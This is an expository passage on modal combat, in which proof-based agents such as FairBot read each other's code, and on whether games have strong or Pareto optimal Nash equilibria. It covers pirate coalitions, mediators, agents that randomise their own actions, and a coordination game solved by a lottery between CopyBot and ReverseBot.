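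Theorem 1 of the post states this in general. Against any strategy, random or not, the other player can win with a probability as close to 1 as they like. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could improve by switching, so both would have to win every time, which is impossible. There is therefore no Nash equilibrium. The same thing happens when two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins.

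The prisoner's dilemma does not lead to this kind of race, because defection guarantees a payoff of at least P. In matching pennies, neither heads nor tails guarantees more than the losing payoff.

### Three pirates and ten coins

Three pirates must divide ten gold coins. Each proposes a division, and if at least two proposals are identical, the pirates divide the coins that way. Otherwise the coins go overboard.

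If all three propose the same division, no pirate can change the result alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is also Pareto optimal for the three together, because a coin for one pirate has to come from another. But some pair can always gain:

| Current division | Pair that can gain | Their new proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 3 | second and third | 0, 5, 5 |
| 0, 5, 5 | first and second | 4, 6, 0 |
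| 4, 6, 0 | first and third | 5, 0, 5 |
| 5, 0, 5 | second and third | 0, 4, 6 |

No division can end this sequence. Any two pirates who agree can take all ten coins, so they can both gain by switching unless they already have ten between them. If all three pairs had ten coins, the pairs' totals would add up to 30. This sum counts each pirate's share twice, so the treasure would have to contain 15 coins. The same calculation applies to average payoffs if the pirates choose their proposals at random, so the game has no strong equilibrium.

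Modal agents do not change this. The two plotters can submit agents that always make the agreed proposal. The third pirate's agent can read their code and discover the plot, but nothing it proposes will affect the division.

The post says the example feels "unfair", since forming alliances is harder than reaching an outcome everyone prefers. It therefore suggests asking only for a Pareto optimal Nash equilibrium, which the pirates game has. For two players, such an equilibrium is the same as a strong equilibrium, so matching pennies still fails. Barasz and colleagues had listed almost the same problem among their open questions. They found it easier to imagine two agents agreeing to cooperate than three agreeing on how to split a prize they lose if no majority forms.

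Modal combat can still protect players against coalitions in some games. Suppose each of three players can contribute 3 points, which gives each of the other two 2 points. If all three contribute, each gets 4 − 3 = 1. In the ordinary game, contributing only lowers a player's own score, so nobody contributes and everyone gets 0. Suppose instead that each player submits a three-player FairBot, which contributes exactly when PA proves that both of the others contribute. By Löb's theorem, all three contribute.

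If two of the players switch agents, the remaining FairBot pays only if both of them still pay. Otherwise the two can receive payments only from each other. Each of these payments costs one of them 3 and gives the other 2, so their combined payoff is at most 0, compared with 2 before they switched. This differs from the pirate game, where two players need nothing from the third. A player who switches alone cannot get more than 1. All three cannot gain together, because each payment adds one point to the total and they already make every possible payment. The three FairBots are therefore a strong equilibrium.

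### Strong equilibria with a mediator

Players can also reach strong equilibria without reading one another's code. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) note in *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* that strong equilibria rarely exist, and they introduce a mediator, a reliable party that offers to play on the players' behalf. The mediator follows a rule that everyone knows in advance, and players may refuse its offer and choose their own actions. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that mediators make desirable outcomes stable against coalitions in a wide range of games.

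In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both accept, and defect for the one who accepts if only one does. If both accept, each gets 2. A player who refuses faces defection and gets at most 0. The mediator's conditional defection has the same effect as FairBot's. A similar rule would protect the three players who pay to help one another.

Players who use a mediator must all trust it, and its rule already specifies which outcome to aim for. In modal combat, each player writes their own agent and needs no trusted party, but the agents must be able to read one another's code, and nobody has chosen an outcome in advance.

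A mediator cannot save the third pirate, because the other two can ignore it and make their own matching proposals. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's *Routing Mediators* studies mediators that differ in how much they know, and shows that one natural class of them can support fair and efficient outcomes in which no group, by changing its members' actions, can make one member better off without making another worse off. But even knowing everything about the plot would not help a mediator here, because it would still control only the third pirate's proposal.

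### Letting agents randomise their own action

Modal combat has no equilibrium in matching pennies because the agents are deterministic. A player can toss a coin to choose an agent, but the opponent's agent can read the agent that was chosen. The post therefore lets the agent itself toss the coin. The opponent's agent can then prove that it plays heads with probability 1/2, but not which side it will show. Two such agents form a Nash equilibrium, and therefore a strong one.

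A randomising agent chooses from a finite list of probability mixtures based on what PA can prove about the probabilities of the other players' actions. For example, it might cooperate with probability 0.9 if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least 0.8, and defect otherwise. The agent's tests must be polynomial inequalities, and all probabilities must be algebraic, meaning that they solve polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients (1/2 and √½ qualify, but π/4 does not). PA can prove or disprove any such inequality between algebraic numbers, so a computer can still use the chain of worlds to compute the outcome of each match.

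By Theorem 5, every game with algebraic payoffs has a Nash equilibrium when players may submit these agents. The ordinary game has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, and it can be chosen so that its probabilities are algebraic. Each player submits an agent that plays their part in that equilibrium and ignores the other agents. Because the other agents don't react when a player switches, switching gains the player nothing, just as in the ordinary game. The equilibrium may be a poor one, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where it consists of two DefectBots.

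Theorem 6 provides a better one. In every such game, there is a Nash equilibrium in which each player submits a single agent, and no other choice of single agents would be a Pareto improvement. The simplest version of the construction has three steps:

1. Take the equilibrium from Theorem 5 as a fallback.
2. If it is not Pareto optimal in the ordinary game, choose a plan that is Pareto optimal and at least as good for everyone. The plan assigns each player an action or a mixture of actions.
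3. Give each player an agent that follows the plan if PA proves that all the others follow it, and otherwise plays that player's part in the fallback.

Everyone follows the plan if PA proves that everyone does, so by Löb's theorem everyone follows it. If one player submits an agent that departs from the plan, PA cannot prove that this agent follows it, so the others revert to the fallback. The fallback is an equilibrium of the ordinary game, so that player gets at most their fallback payoff, which is no more than the plan gave them.

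The proof in the post also covers fallback agents that respond to one another. These agents must start as if the match had just begun, because their responses could otherwise depend on what happened while everyone still followed the plan. If a player first departs from the plan at wk, the others act at wk+1 as the fallback agents would at w0, at wk+2 as they would at w1, and so on.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the fallback is mutual defection and the plan can be mutual cooperation. The agent from step 3 is then FairBot, so Theorem 6 extends FairBot's design to every game.

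The construction also does better than FairBot and PrudentBot in the 10, 2, 1, 0 game, where those two agents get 2 each. The best plan that treats both players equally is for each to cooperate with probability 4/7. Each player submits an agent that does this if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with probability exactly 4/7, and otherwise defects. Both players average 23/7, or about 3.29, and a player who departs from the plan gets at most 1. These agents have rank 0, while deterministic agents of bounded rank cannot give either player more than 2 in equilibrium.

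Even so, the post describes Theorem 6 as "not very satisfying". The theorem compares the equilibrium only with other choices of single agents, but players have no good reason not to draw their agents at random. In the 10, 2, 1, 0 game, they could average 5 each that way.

Theorem 7 shows that this game has no Pareto optimal Nash equilibrium with agents of bounded rank, even when the agents may randomise:

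1. By drawing suitable agents at random, the players can divide an average total of 10 in any proportion. A Pareto optimal result must therefore have a total of 10, which requires exactly one player to defect in every match.
2. An agent that randomises its own action cannot guarantee this, because sometimes both players will cooperate or both will defect. All the agents must therefore be deterministic.
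3. Deterministic agents of bounded rank give each player at most 2 in equilibrium, for a total of at most 4.

The theorem leaves open equilibria with agents of unbounded rank, like the one that gives each player 5 when all agents are deterministic.

### Two open questions

The post ends with the question of whether every game has a Pareto optimal Nash equilibrium when agents may randomise. It calls a positive answer "pretty plausible", although some games would need agents of unbounded rank. The general question appears to have no published answer, but the construction for Theorem 6 settles it for games where the plan can assign each player a definite action and no lottery over outcomes would be better for everyone. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1 is such a game, but the version with payoffs 10, 2, 1 and 0 is not.

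The post also asks whether players who draw agents of bounded rank at random can ever reach equilibrium payoffs that are out of reach when each submits a single agent. They can, as a small coordination game shows. Row and Column both want to choose the same action, but Row prefers A and Column prefers B:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays B** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

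Each player tosses a fair coin between two agents of rank 0, which we can call CopyBot and ReverseBot:

| Agent | Plays A against Z exactly when | Action at w0 | Action at higher worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopyBot | □(□⊥ → Z plays A) | A | A if Z played A at w0, otherwise B |
| ReverseBot | ¬□(□⊥ → Z plays A) | B | B if Z played A at w0, otherwise A |

If both players draw the same agent, both agents play A. If they draw different ones, both play B. Each player therefore averages (4 + 2)/2 = 3.

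Suppose Row submits a different agent. Every boxed sentence holds at w0, so Row's agent does the same thing there whether it faces CopyBot or ReverseBot. One of those two then plays A and the other plays B. (If Row's agent randomises at w0, it is not certain to play A, so CopyBot plays B and ReverseBot plays A.) Column therefore plays A half the time, whatever Row submits. Row gets at most 4 when Column plays A and at most 2 when Column plays B, so Row cannot average more than 3. The same reasoning applies to Column, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

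Single agents cannot produce 3 each. The two payoffs add up to 6 only when the actions match. Two agents that toss separate coins are certain to match only if both always play A or both always play B, and those outcomes give 4 and 2, or 2 and 4.

### Games with several good outcomes

The coordination game has at least three strong equilibria. Both players can aim for A, both can aim for B, or both can use the lottery between CopyBot and ReverseBot. In each, the payoffs add up to 6, the highest total in the game, so the players can't both gain by leaving. The players can't use the test for a strong equilibrium to choose among the three.

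Barasz and colleagues warned in 2014 that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game between themselves into a coordination or bargaining game, but provide no insight into how to resolve it.

For example, suppose that Row and Column both submit agents of the kind used for Theorem 6, but Row's plan is for both to play A and Column's is for both to play B. The fallback is the ordinary game's mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each player chooses their preferred action with probability 2/3. Row's agent finds no proof that Column's agent plays A, and Column's finds no proof that Row's plays B, so both revert to the fallback and each player averages 4/3. Either player could have had 2 by accepting the other's plan, but each would rather the other gave way. The lottery would be a fair compromise, but it also works only if both players adopt it.

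The post began with the idea that Pareto optimal equilibria in every game would be a good sign for modal combat as a model of coordination. Without them, modal combat might be a "one-act pony" that performs badly outside the prisoner's dilemma. The need for agents of unbounded rank left the post's author unsure how to interpret the results. One commenter replied that modal combat was "increasingly deprecated", partly for reasons given in the post, and that studying decision theory with logical inductors was more promising.

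A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or disproved them, and improves those probabilities as it computes for longer. An agent that used one could act on the probability that its opponent would cooperate, without needing a proof. The comment is one person's opinion, and research on proof-based agents has continued, including the work on limited proof search and its formalisation in Lean. Probabilities also would not determine which plan Row and Column should adopt. Barasz and colleagues expected that replacing provability with probabilistic reasoning would allow mixed strategies, which would introduce all the complexities of bargaining games and some new ones.
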